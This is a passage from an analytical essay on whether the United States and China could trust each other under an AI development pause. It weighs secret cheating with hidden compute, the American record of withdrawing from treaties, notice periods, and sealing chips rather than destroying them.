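Chinese officials can make the same argument against trusting the United States. If American companies secretly continued at a quarter of the normal pace while China stopped, China would fall another three months behind every year. China would also find it harder to detect cheating than the United States would. With sixteen times as much computing power as all the Chinese labs together, the leading American labs could hide 5% of theirs, and that 5% would equal about four fifths of the Chinese total.

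Beijing has reason to wonder why Washington wants to lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union fell. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls reminding someone he met in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had eventually coordinated on nuclear weapons, and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

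The United States has also withdrawn from several agreements. In 2002 President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years. Hendrycks and colleagues use that treaty as their model of how rivals can preserve mutual vulnerability, so its end counts against relying on one. Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020.

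These cases don't all support Beijing equally well. Washington accused Russia of breaking the missile and Open Skies treaties before leaving them, and a country doesn't have to keep its side of a bargain indefinitely if the other side has stopped. The missile defence treaty is a better example for China, because Bush left mainly to build defences that it banned. The Iran deal is the best example, because China had helped negotiate it and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits before Trump restored the sanctions.

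In each of these cases, the United States acted openly rather than cheating in secret. The three treaties allowed members to leave after giving notice, and the United States did so. The Iran deal is harder to classify, because it was a political agreement with no such clause and the United States went back on its promise to lift sanctions, but this was also public knowledge the same day.

A country could gain much more by secretly breaking an AI agreement than by openly leaving it. If it must give six months' notice and obey the limits until the notice expires, a rival that needs three months to restart loses no ground. If it runs a secret project for a year before anyone finds it, it gets a 15-month head start on the same rival. A notice period would protect the United States if China kept the agreement until it had caught up and then left, and it would protect China if a new American president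 withdrew.

It would not protect a country that had given up something it couldn't get back. Iran, for example, had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before Trump left the deal. China would therefore probably resist destroying its chips and prefer to switch them off under seal. The United States would prefer this too, because it wants to be able to resume quickly. The drawback, which Aarne and Petrie describe, is that two countries with warehouses full of working chips could restart a race very fast if the agreement failed.
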